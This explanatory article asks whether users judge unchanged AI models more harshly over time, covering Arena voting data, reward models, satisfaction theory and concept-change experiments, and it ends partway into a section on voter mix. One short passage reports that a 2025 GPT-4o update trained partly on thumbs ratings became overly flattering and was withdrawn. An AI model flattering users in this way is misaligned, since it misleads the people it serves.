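# How exposure to AI models affects users' expectations and rating standards

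## What does it mean for users' standards to drift?

Standard drift is a change over time in the standards people use to judge AI answers, rather than in the answers themselves. A person's rating standard is how good an answer must be and which features count in its favour, and it may shift as the person gets used to AI. Someone who was impressed by a passable AI-written sonnet in 2023 may be unimpressed by a better one today. Users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini click a thumb under a reply, vote for the better of two replies, or score replies for pay. Developers use these judgments to train new models and compare models with one another, which works best if the raters' standards stay the same.

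### Collecting the judgments

The best-known public source of such judgments is a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question or task, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason for asking for a choice instead of a score: it is hard to get so many different people to apply one grading rubric. Voters who cannot choose have also been able to click "tie" or "both are bad". While it was called LMArena, the site told visitors they might find that neither answer met their standards. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes and over ten million monthly users.

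Chatbot users mostly see one answer at a time and rate it, if at all, with a thumb, a heart or stars. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how to train a model on such clicks by recording each as 1 for positive or 0 for negative. It focuses on heart reactions, but a user's return to the chatbot the next day could also serve as a signal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, did something similar for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and found that thumbs reflect users' habits as well as the quality of answers. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. Many clicked at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or goodnight. The ratio of positive to negative clicks also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image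 generation, so the average rating can change just because people start using a chatbot for something else.

Paid raters follow written rules. Under the guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of such ratings, they score each answer for helpfulness, say whether one is slightly or much better than the other, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They can mark a pair "neither response is valid" only if both answers are so poor that picking a winner would be pointless.

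Users make a relative judgment when they pick the better of two answers shown together. They make an absolute judgment when they give a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a "both are bad" vote, because they are comparing what they see with a standard they have in mind. Drift affects the two kinds of judgment very differently, and much of the data that developers use mixes them.

### From judgments to reward models and leaderboards

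Developers store the judgments in preference datasets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical entry as a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. According to the book, these labels are not ground truth, because raters work under time pressure, reasonable people disagree, and a rater may choose a confident wrong answer.

From these entries developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score S. The usual recipe is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

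P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the probabilities, and a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is good. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also notes that this kind of reward model does not provide an absolute measure.

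Rho and Lee (2025) show the harm this does in practice in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. A common technique has a model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score, but on a hard prompt that answer may just be the least bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting raters reject every answer and training on those rejections too. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, also gave raters a "neither" option, but those pairs were dropped before training.

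During the assistant's training, the reward model scores its answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model's answers had become too flattering. The company also looks at these ratings and side-by-side preferences when it tests a new version on a small share of users.

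Leaderboards also use the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score per model. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it ranks a model (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*) and counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous (*FAQ*). For votes without a winner, Chatbot Arena adopted a rule that counts a draw as both a win and a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together, according to Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, treat "both are bad" votes the same way when they compute ratings, as half a win for each model, so a vote that neither answer was good counts as evidence that the two models are evenly matched.

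### A simple model of one verdict

Chen and colleagues, who used Arena's records to ask whether voters grew harsher towards unchanged models, describe a vote in terms of how good each answer seems to the voter and how good it has to be. It helps to split the first of these into quality and style:

u = quality + w × style

Here u is the value a person perceives in an answer. Style is any feature other than substance that might sway a judgment, such as length, bullet points or flattery. The taste weight w is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the person's judgment. It can be negative, for example when flattery annoys the reader. The acceptance threshold r is the lowest u at which the person accepts an answer. Given two answers, the person prefers the one with the higher u, but rejects both if even the higher u is below r.

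To see which answer wins, subtract one value from the other:

u(A) − u(B) = [quality(A) − quality(B)] + w × [style(A) − style(B)]

A user whose threshold r has risen will reject more answers but, if made to choose between two, will choose as before, because r does not enter the comparison. A change in the taste weight w can affect both acceptance and choice, though it affects choice only when the two answers differ in the amount of the feature. Suppose A is plain, with quality 1.0 and style 0, while B is long and heavily formatted, with quality 0.6 and style 1. When w is 0.2, A wins by 1.0 to 0.8. When w rises to 0.6, B wins by 1.2 to 1.0, though neither answer has changed. If r is 1.1, the user rejects both answers at the lower w but accepts B at the higher one.

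A small change in the threshold r can noticeably change how often voters reject both answers. Suppose that, across many votes on the same two models, the perceived value of the better answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If r is −1.0, voters reject both answers 15.9% of the time. If r is −0.7, they reject both 24.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a rise of about this size for some pairs of unchanged models between 2023 and 2024. The preferred answer in each pair stays the same, so the ranking doesn't change.

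The same change in r can change the rejection rate by different amounts. For a very strong pair of models, raising r from −2.0 to −1.7 lifts rejections only from 2.3% to 4.5%, so a small rise in rejections of excellent models can reflect as large a shift in standards as a big rise in rejections of middling ones. If the models improve by 0.3 while the threshold also rises by 0.3, rejections stay at 15.9% and the ratings do not show either change. Researchers therefore look for frozen models, which do not change, such as dated snapshots or models with fixed published weights.

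On a site with a "both are bad" button, a voter who rejects both answers doesn't record which was less bad, so a higher threshold removes some comparisons from the data. Chen and colleagues point out that the stronger model keeps its share of the remaining votes only if the missing comparisons would have split the same way. Rho and Lee's statistical model satisfies that condition by construction. In it, the chance that a rater picks answer A is proportional to exp(V(A) − C), where V(A) is A's underlying value and C is the rater's threshold for that prompt. C cancels when the chance of picking A is divided by the chance of picking B, leaving exp(V(A) − V(B)). This result depends on a convenient assumption about the randomness in people's choices, which Rho and Lee call a tolerable approximation when the prompt is fixed.

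Even when the order of models on a leaderboard holds, the gaps between them can shrink. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner, and a vote of "both are bad" counts as half a win for each. On Arena's chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, the stronger model leads by about 100 points when voters judge both answers bad in 15.9% of pairs, and by about 90 when they do so in 24.2%.

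### Other reasons why ratings fall

A fall in ratings is weak evidence of drift until researchers have ruled out other explanations. The most obvious is that the model changed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under the same name, so two people who rated "GPT-4o" a few months apart may have rated different versions.

Prompts also change, and people may bring harder ones once they learn what a model can do. Rho and Lee add that the threshold depends on the prompt, since a rater will forgive a small slip in a story but not in a factual answer. Tang and colleagues had a language model grade 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A change in the mix of prompts can therefore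 change the mix of votes even if nobody's standard changes.

Average ratings can also change because different people are rating. This is a rater-pool change, and it can result from a platform's decision. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that members of a Discord community could vote on videos others had requested until March 2026, when Arena restricted voting to the person who wrote the prompt.

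The interface matters for similar reasons. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, one in ten of which it had been turning into two-model contests. These contests had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena discarded skipped votes, so every vote it counted had a winner. Voters in these contests also favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena corrected its ratings for both biases, but raw votes from before and after that spring are not directly comparable.

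| Reason for lower ratings | What moves in the model | Rejections of both answers | Choice between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Quality or style of its answers | Can rise | Can change |
| Harder prompts | Quality of the answers, often r too | Rise | Changes if one model copes better |
| Different raters | r and w, through who is voting | Can rise | Can change |
| Changed interface | Which verdicts people can give, and how they read | Can rise | Can change |
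| Closer scrutiny | Perceived quality | Rise | Changes if one answer hides more flaws |
| Higher threshold | r | Rise | Stays the same |
| Changed taste | w | Can rise or fall | Can change |

Of the seven changes, only closer scrutiny, a higher threshold and a changed taste occur within the judge. Votes alone are often not enough to distinguish the seven. For example, harder prompts that hurt both models equally increase rejections without changing the ranking, as does a higher threshold. Closer scrutiny is even harder to distinguish from a higher threshold. A reader who starts checking citations will find errors that a skimmer misses, so the same answer looks worse to that reader even though the threshold r has not changed. If checking lowers the reader's opinion of both answers by the same amount, its effect on votes is identical to that of a rise in r, and Chen and colleagues concede that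 their data cannot separate the two.

Ruling out changes in the model, the prompts, the pool of raters and the interface would show that the judges have changed, but not that AI models changed them. People may have grown stricter because they now rely on AI for work where mistakes have serious consequences, because they have read news stories about invented citations, or because voting has taught them where to look for flaws. Arena's log does not record which other AI systems a voter had used. The average strength of the models on the site also rose almost linearly with time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew over the same months would fit the harsher verdicts equally well. To test whether AI exposure is the cause, Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people work with stronger AI and others with weaker AI before they all rate the same saved answers.

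## Why would satisfaction depend on what users expected?

Consumer researchers have long explained satisfaction as a comparison between what people expected from a product and what they got. If people judge AI answers the same way, a better model can make an older one disappointing even though the older one has not changed. The theory also allows for high expectations to raise satisfaction, because people who expect a lot sometimes see what they expected to see.

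### Satisfaction as a gap

In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), the marketing scholar Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends on a person's expectation and on expectation disconfirmation, the gap between what the person expected and what they received. The gap is positive when a product exceeds the expectation and negative when it falls short. In the model, satisfaction then affects people's attitudes and their intention to buy. Oliver found support for the model in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination.

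A fuller version of the theory adds performance, as the customer perceives it. Newcastle University's review of the theory describes these links between the four variables:

| A rise in | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Lowers disconfirmation | A high expectation is harder to beat |
| Perceived performance | Raises disconfirmation | Good performance beats more expectations |
| Disconfirmation | Raises satisfaction | People enjoy a pleasant surprise |
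| Perceived performance | Raises satisfaction | People value good performance even when they saw it coming |
| Expectation | Raises perceived performance | People tend to see what they expected |
| Expectation | Raises satisfaction | People who find performance hard to judge rely on what they expected |

Suppose Ana and Ben ask a chatbot for the same summary, and both rate the answer 7 out of 10. Ana expected a 5 and Ben expected a 9, so the gap between rating and expectation is +2 for Ana and −2 for Ben. If satisfaction depended only on this gap, the same answer would please Ana and disappoint Ben, and each person's expectation would be their acceptance threshold r.

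The last two rows of the table work in the other direction. Researchers call this assimilation: people's judgments move towards what they expected. A simple formula, which leaves out the effect on perceived performance, shows how assimilation competes with disappointment:

satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (performance − expectation)

Each extra point of expectation changes satisfaction by a − b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, Ana's satisfaction is 2.2 and Ben's is 0.6. If the weights are swapped, Ana's is 3.4 and Ben's is 5.0, so Ben, who expected more, is happier with the same answer. Whether high expectations hurt ratings therefore depends on which weight is larger, which researchers have to measure. Falling short of expectations also tends to affect satisfaction more than exceeding them. With the original weights, counting shortfalls double lowers Ben's satisfaction from 0.6 to −0.6.

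As with the threshold r, a change in expectation does not affect which of two answers a person prefers.

An expectation is a prediction, which is not quite the same as a requirement. A user may expect a chatbot to get a tax question wrong, receive an answer that is slightly less wrong than expected, and still reject it. According to Newcastle University, critics of the theory similarly say it has trouble explaining why some users stay dissatisfied with a product that exceeded their expectations. Conversely, many people found early versions of Windows very useful despite their instability, because they had no set idea of how stable an operating system should be. The threshold r probably rises with expectations, but it also depends on what the person needs the answer for.

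In 2001 Anol Bhattacherjee's *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* adapted Oliver's theory, which dealt with buying, to explain why people keep using software and online services. In his model, confirmation (how well the system lived up to expectations) raises both perceived usefulness and satisfaction. Perceived usefulness also raises satisfaction, and usefulness and satisfaction each raise the intention to keep using the system. A survey of online banking users supported the model.

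Bhattacherjee dropped performance as a separate variable, assuming that confirmation already captures its effect. In Bhattacherjee's theory, perceived usefulness replaces expectation once people have used the system. Experience can therefore change people's expectations, but only of the system they are using. Someone who has worked for a year with an AI model that hasn't changed should no longer be surprised by how well or badly it performs.

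### Where the reference point comes from

Oliver's theory takes a person's expectation before buying as given. For AI, how that expectation changes is more important, and Chen and colleagues draw on older psychology research to explain it.

Harry Helson proposed that people judge things against an adaptation level, a reference point formed from their past experience of similar things. If that level were a plain average, a user who had seen answers worth 4, 5 and 6 would have a level of 5, so an answer worth 6 would seem good. Three answers from a better model, worth 8, 8 and 9, would raise the level to 6.7, and an answer worth 6 would then seem poor. Because each new answer is a small part of a long history, Chen and colleagues expected that seeing one strong model would not make a voter noticeably harsher on the next vote.

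Users' reference point for an AI model comes from the whole category of AI models. A person can therefore become less satisfied with a model that hasn't changed because of what other models can do. Someone new to a chatbot can also arrive with high standards formed by using another one.

Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, found signs that satisfaction depends on expectations. They studied 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, for four weeks in 2024 and answered three rounds of open questions. Participants who treated it as a search tool were often disappointed because they held it to standards formed on other AI systems, while those who treated it as a social chatbot forgave more mistakes. The sample is small, and participants chose how to see the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in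 other ways.

In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described adaptation over a lifetime as a hedonic treadmill, on which improvements raise the reference point and people's evaluations drift back to where they were. Suppose that each time Ana uses the chatbot, her expectation moves halfway towards the quality of the answer she just received. If the answers stay at 7, the gap between them and her expectation shrinks from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5. To keep the gap at 2, the answers must improve by one point each time.

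In this example the gap shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. Getting used to one model can explain why a user's delight fades, but not why the user would come to find the same model bad. That happens only if the user's expectations rise above what the model delivers, for example because the user has tried something better.

Economists have found that rising national income has not brought lasting increases in reported happiness, which fits the treadmill. This could mean that people became no happier, or that they became happier but also came to expect more from a life they would call "very happy". Star ratings of chatbots are ambiguous in the same way. A user who once gave five stars and now gives similar answers four may enjoy them less, or may have started to keep five stars for better ones. A developer who trains on the ratings has to deal with a changed label either way, but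 the user has lost something only if they enjoy the answers less.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory gives a more exact account of how labels depend on context. In this theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best they have seen and partly by its rank among everything they have seen. With equal weights, and both positions running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

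judgment = ½ × position in the range + ½ × position in the ranking

Suppose a user has seen five answers worth 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. The answer worth 60 is halfway up both the range and the ranking, so the user's judgment of it is 0.5. If poor answers become rarer and the five are worth 40, 60, 70, 75 and 80, the answer worth 60 is still halfway up the range, but it ranks second from the bottom, a position of 0.25. The user's judgment of it falls to 0.375, the average of 0.5 and 0.25, although the worst and best answers are as good as before.

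The result also depends on how bad the remaining failures are. If the one poor answer is worth 0 instead of 40, the answer worth 60 sits three quarters of the way up the range, and users' judgment of it returns to 0.5. Users could therefore stay content with a model's middling answers if its failures are rare but very bad.

### When bad cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed in seven experiments how quickly people can change what they count as part of a category. In one, 48 Harvard students saw 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and pressed a key to say whether the person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60 that ranged from not very threatening to very threatening. For a randomly chosen half of the students, 50% of the faces came from the threatening end throughout. For the others,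 that share was 50% for the first 200 faces, fell to 40%, 28% and then 16% over the next 150, and stayed at 6% for the last 450.

The students who saw a steady mix judged the same faces the same way at the beginning and the end. Those who saw fewer and fewer threatening faces began to see threats in some faces they would have judged non-threatening earlier.

The effect also appeared when people judged written material, a task closer to judging AI answers. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. When that share fell to about 4%, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

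The other five experiments used dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, students called more purplish dots blue, whether the change was gradual or sudden and even when the researchers had told them it would happen. When blue dots became more common, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

In one of these experiments, some students were instructed to judge each colour the same way throughout, and some of them could also win $10 for being among the five most consistent. Neither measure stopped the shift. In Levari and colleagues' statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the prize, so money may weaken the effect.

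If people's idea of a "bad answer" shifts the way their idea of a "threatening face" did, raters will start to count better answers as bad as models improve. A rater who used to see a bad answer half the time and now sees one in sixteen would start to reject answers they used to accept. The change should mostly affect ratings of middling answers, since excellent and terrible ones are far from the boundary. It should also reverse if raters go back to seeing many weak answers. A reminder in the rating guidelines to stay consistent would probably not prevent it. The students made hundreds of judgments in one sitting, as a paid rater might, so the prediction is less certain for someone who votes on a few answers a month.

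Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes one explanation, range-frequency theory. When threatening faces are rare, an ambiguous face ranks among the more threatening ones a person has seen lately. The paper cites a later study by Levari in which the rare category became more extreme as it became rarer. The added extremity reduced or removed the effect, much as the answer worth 0 did in the example above.

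The shift seems to involve more than wording. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the colour result. When people rated only how similar the colours looked, without category names, their ratings still depended on whether the colours were evenly mixed or 90% from one category.

Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Each of the 51 people in the analysis did the task once with feedback on every answer and once without. As blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in the original experiments, but fewer with it. The result with feedback fits a well-known problem in airport security, where baggage screeners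 miss more weapons when weapons are rare.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about saying "yes". In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the feedback round first did not widen the category afterwards, so the caution carried over.

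AI users get feedback on some tasks but not others. A programmer can run a model's code and see it fail, but a reader has no comparable test for a poem. If these results carry over to AI, better models would make people stricter about poems but could make programmers less likely to question doubtful code.

Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor point to studies in which people widened a category when they judged women's body size but not men's, which suggests that existing stereotypes play a part. They also trained a small neural network on labelled examples. When one category became rare, the network made the opposite error and missed 39% of the cases that belonged to it. An error-minimising learner trained on correct labels therefore behaves more like the participants who received feedback in Lyu and colleagues' study than like the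 students in Levari and colleagues' study.

### When high expectations raise ratings

Assimilation should be strongest when people find it hard to tell how good a product is, as with many AI answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical or emotional advice often cannot check the advice, and may judge it partly by what they have heard about the chatbot.

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes how Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues tested this with a mental health chatbot. They randomly divided 310 people into three groups. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and the third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for up to about half an hour and rated it. Within each group, half used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used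 a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

Most people who were told that the chatbot was caring (88%) or had no motives (79%) believed it, but only 44% of those told that it was malicious did. People in the "caring" group also gave their chatbots higher ratings for mental health advice, although everyone used the same software.

However, the groups had different conversations even though they used the same software. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly. This difference grew as the conversation went on. The higher ratings may therefore reflect warmer replies as well as more generous rating. Having all three groups rate the same saved conversation would have separated these two effects.

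The results for ELIZA are consistent with two explanations. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the description changed people's experience of GPT-3 but not of ELIZA, while MIT News reports only that the effects were larger with GPT-3. If GPT-3 was rated higher because it responded warmly to warm users, the description would have less effect on ratings of a program with fixed rules. But ELIZA's replies may also have been too limited for people to keep believing that it cared.

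This experiment also differs from switching from a better model to a worse one. The researchers planted a belief about the chatbot's motives, not its ability, and measured the belief's effect after a single session. Someone who has used a stronger model can compare the weaker one with it and notice exactly what is missing. Marketing a new model as brilliant could therefore raise its first ratings through assimilation, while months of using it could lower people's ratings of older models.

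### What surveys of ChatGPT users can show

Most researchers who apply these theories to chatbots have used Bhattacherjee's model and a questionnaire. *Understanding Continuance Intention of Generative AI in Education* (2025) surveyed 282 university students in Korean in March 2025. The model accounted for 75.1% of the variation in their satisfaction and 64.1% of the variation in their intention to keep using generative AI.

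| Link | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Confirmation to satisfaction | 0.752 |
| Confirmation to perceived usefulness | 0.394 |
| Satisfaction to intention to continue | 0.347 |
| Perceived usefulness to intention to continue | 0.303 |
| Perceived usefulness to satisfaction | 0.142 |

A path coefficient gives the size of a link when the other causes in the model stay the same. For example, if two students find generative AI equally useful but one scores a standard deviation higher on confirmation, the model predicts that this student will be about three quarters of a standard deviation more satisfied. Confirmation has a correlation of 0.862 with satisfaction and alone accounts for 74.3% of the variation in it. Adding usefulness raises this by less than one percentage point.

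*Unlocking Educational Potential* (Ngo, An and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 435 students at eight Vietnamese universities about ChatGPT. Students who felt that ChatGPT had met their expectations also found it more useful and more satisfying, but how useful they found it was not significantly linked to how satisfied they were.

These surveys show that people who say a chatbot met their expectations also say they are satisfied with it, but they do not show that expectations rise, because they never measure expectations directly. Their questions about confirmation measure only the difference between expectation and experience. A student who expected a chatbot to be a 5 last year and found it to be a 7 would report the same pleasant surprise as one who expected a 7 this year and found a 9. Expectations would have risen by two points, but the questionnaire would show no change.

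The questions also require students to recall what they expected before they first used the tool, perhaps two years earlier. Someone who likes ChatGPT may conclude that it must have lived up to expectations. Satisfaction would then cause the confirmation score, which would produce the same correlation as confirmation causing satisfaction. The Korean-language survey passed a standard statistical check that its confirmation and satisfaction scales measure different things, but that check cannot show which came first.

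A one-time survey also compares different people, and heavy and light users may have differed before either group used a chatbot. A survey of current users is also likely to miss people who tried a chatbot, were disappointed and gave up, and high expectations may have mattered most for them.

*Understanding Continuance Intention of Generative AI in Education* recommends following users over time. To test for rising expectations, researchers could ask people how good they expect an answer to be before they see it, have them rate the answer, and repeat this months later. The answer would have to be the same both times, to rule out a change in the model.

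## Do people judge unchanged models more harshly over time?

Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters increasingly rejected both answers between May 2023 and August 2024, even when neither model had changed. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, voters who picked a winner still chose the stronger model about as often as before. A much smaller study found that smokers who used a quit-smoking chatbot six months after ChatGPT's release liked it less than a different group had liked the same chatbot just before the release. There is strong evidence that verdicts became harsher, but much weaker evidence that better AI was the cause.

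### Comparing each pair of models with itself

LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, published a log of votes so that others could reproduce its leaderboard. For each vote, the log records the two models, the verdict, the time, the prompt's language, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and a scrambled voter code. It doesn't include the text of the prompts or answers.

Chen and colleagues first sorted the log's 129 models by whether they could have changed. They treated 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with published weights as frozen. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could point to different models at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, 70% of all votes in the period.

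The overall share of "both are bad" votes can hide a change in standards, because Arena keeps adding better models. Suppose voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair of models and 10% of the time for a strong pair, and the weak pair gets 80% of the votes. The overall rate is 26%. A year later the rates have risen to 35% and 15%, but the strong pair now gets 80% of the votes, so the overall rate has fallen to 19% even though voters have become harsher towards both pairs.

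To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues used a regression with pair fixed effects:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own level, which accounts for how good its two models are, so the slope β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change. In the example, the regression would estimate a rise of 5 points over the year, even though the overall rate fell by 7. The method also handles the way Arena chose its pairs. Chiang and colleagues explain that the site showed closely matched models more often because it needed more votes to rank them.

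### More rejections, same preferences

Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard error was 0.18, so the true rise is probably between about 1.4 and 2.1 points a month. In 2024 alone, the share rose by 1.91 points a month. Neither rate could continue for long, because even at 1.71 points a month voters would reject every answer within about four years.

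Most pairs were on the site only briefly, and half of the votes went to pairs whose votes spanned about two months or less. The trend over the whole period therefore comes from linking many short, overlapping records. By this method, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, but hardly any single pair was on the site long enough to show such a rise directly. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, mostly older open models, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

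A simpler comparison, without the regression, uses the fourteen pairs of models that had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. The pairs included small open models as well as some of the best models of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0.

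The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month while the share of ties hardly changed. If voters had simply become worse at telling answers apart, ties would probably have risen and the stronger model would have won less often. In 2024 the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that named a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows for a change of at most about 2 points in either direction over those seven and a half months, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

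The preferences were less steady in 2023. During the first months, when the site had few models and few voters, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below its starting level. The finding that preferences held steady therefore depends on votes from 2024, which made up 92% of the total.

Careless voting cannot explain this pattern either. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that people come to Arena for free access to AI models and that the site gives them no particular reason to vote carefully. But someone who clicks at random chooses "both are bad", "tie" and each of the two models equally often, so more random clicking would have raised the share of ties and brought the stronger model's share closer to half.

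Across the whole site, harsher voting roughly cancelled out the improvement in the models. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a draw as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Prompts, models and website

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes and with many adjustments. The rise appeared in all 28 versions in their main set of checks and was statistically significant in 27. The table gives some of these results, along with results from analyses that follow individual voters.

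| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for language, code, maths and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Pairs of models with steady answer lengths | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
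| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The most obvious rival explanation is that prompts became harder. LMSYS used a language model to label every prompt afterwards for seven signs of difficulty, such as whether it needed specialist knowledge or problem solving. It used the same labelling model throughout, which matters because a change of labelling model can look like a change in the prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a sharp drop in the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" that came largely from a switch to a stricter labelling model.

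Adjusting for the labels barely changed the trend, but labels are a crude substitute for the prompts themselves. Two prompts can both be labeled easy even if one contains a trick that the voter has learned AI models get wrong. A group of prompts that many visitors had sent was the closest thing to a fixed set of questions. For those prompts, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but the standard error of 0.96 was too large to rule out no rise.

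Chen and colleagues also estimated how closely unrecorded features of the prompts would have to be tied to the passage of time to account for the whole trend. The recorded features explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. If a complete record would explain 2.6%, the unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as closely tied to time as the recorded ones. If it would explain 10%, they would need to be only 2.7 times as closely tied. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, so harder prompts could still explain part of the rise.

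A frozen model can also give different answers if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or shortens its maximum reply. The log doesn't record such changes, but it does record answer lengths. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models and found that only eight passed a strict test for steady answer length. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month, for example, while those from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2%. Some of these changes may come from differences in the prompts, though the check adjusted for prompt length and whether the prompt was in English.

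For pairs of the eight steady models, the rejection rate rose by 1.16 percentage points a month, about a third less than the main estimate. Changes in how companies ran the models may account for some of the rise in the main estimate. But voters also rejected these pairs less often on average (11.9% of the time), and when the rejection rate is lower, the same increase in the acceptance threshold r adds fewer rejections.

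Rejections also rose significantly on pairs that included seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with enough votes to study separately. The changes were so similar that votes on the other models predicted most of each model's trend, which also made it possible to remove the trend from the ratings. Problems with individual models would not normally appear at the same time at several competing companies.

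The website's programmers also edited the code of the voting page 56 times during the period, and eleven of the edits were large. Chen and colleagues found that sudden jumps in rejections were no bigger on average at the large edits than at comparison dates. While the page stayed the same, rejections rose by between 1.03 and 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

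On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by almost 9 points. The cause is unknown, though a sudden influx of different voters could have caused the jump. Leaving out that week reduces the overall trend only to 1.56 points a month, but the jump means that the August figures exaggerate how far standards had risen by the end.

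Rejections rose about as fast for strong pairs of models as for weak ones, by 1.63 points a month among the weakest third of pairs and by about 1.75 in each of the other two thirds. The experiments with faces and research proposals suggest that rejections should rise most for middling answers when bad ones become rare. This comparison is a poor test of that prediction, because voters rejected even the strongest third 14.5% of the time, so all three groups produced plenty of borderline answers.

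### Returning voters and newcomers

Average ratings of a product often fall because early buyers like it more than later ones. The mix of raters on Arena could have changed in a similar way, with AI enthusiasts coming first and sceptics later. In that case, each person's verdicts would have stayed the same.

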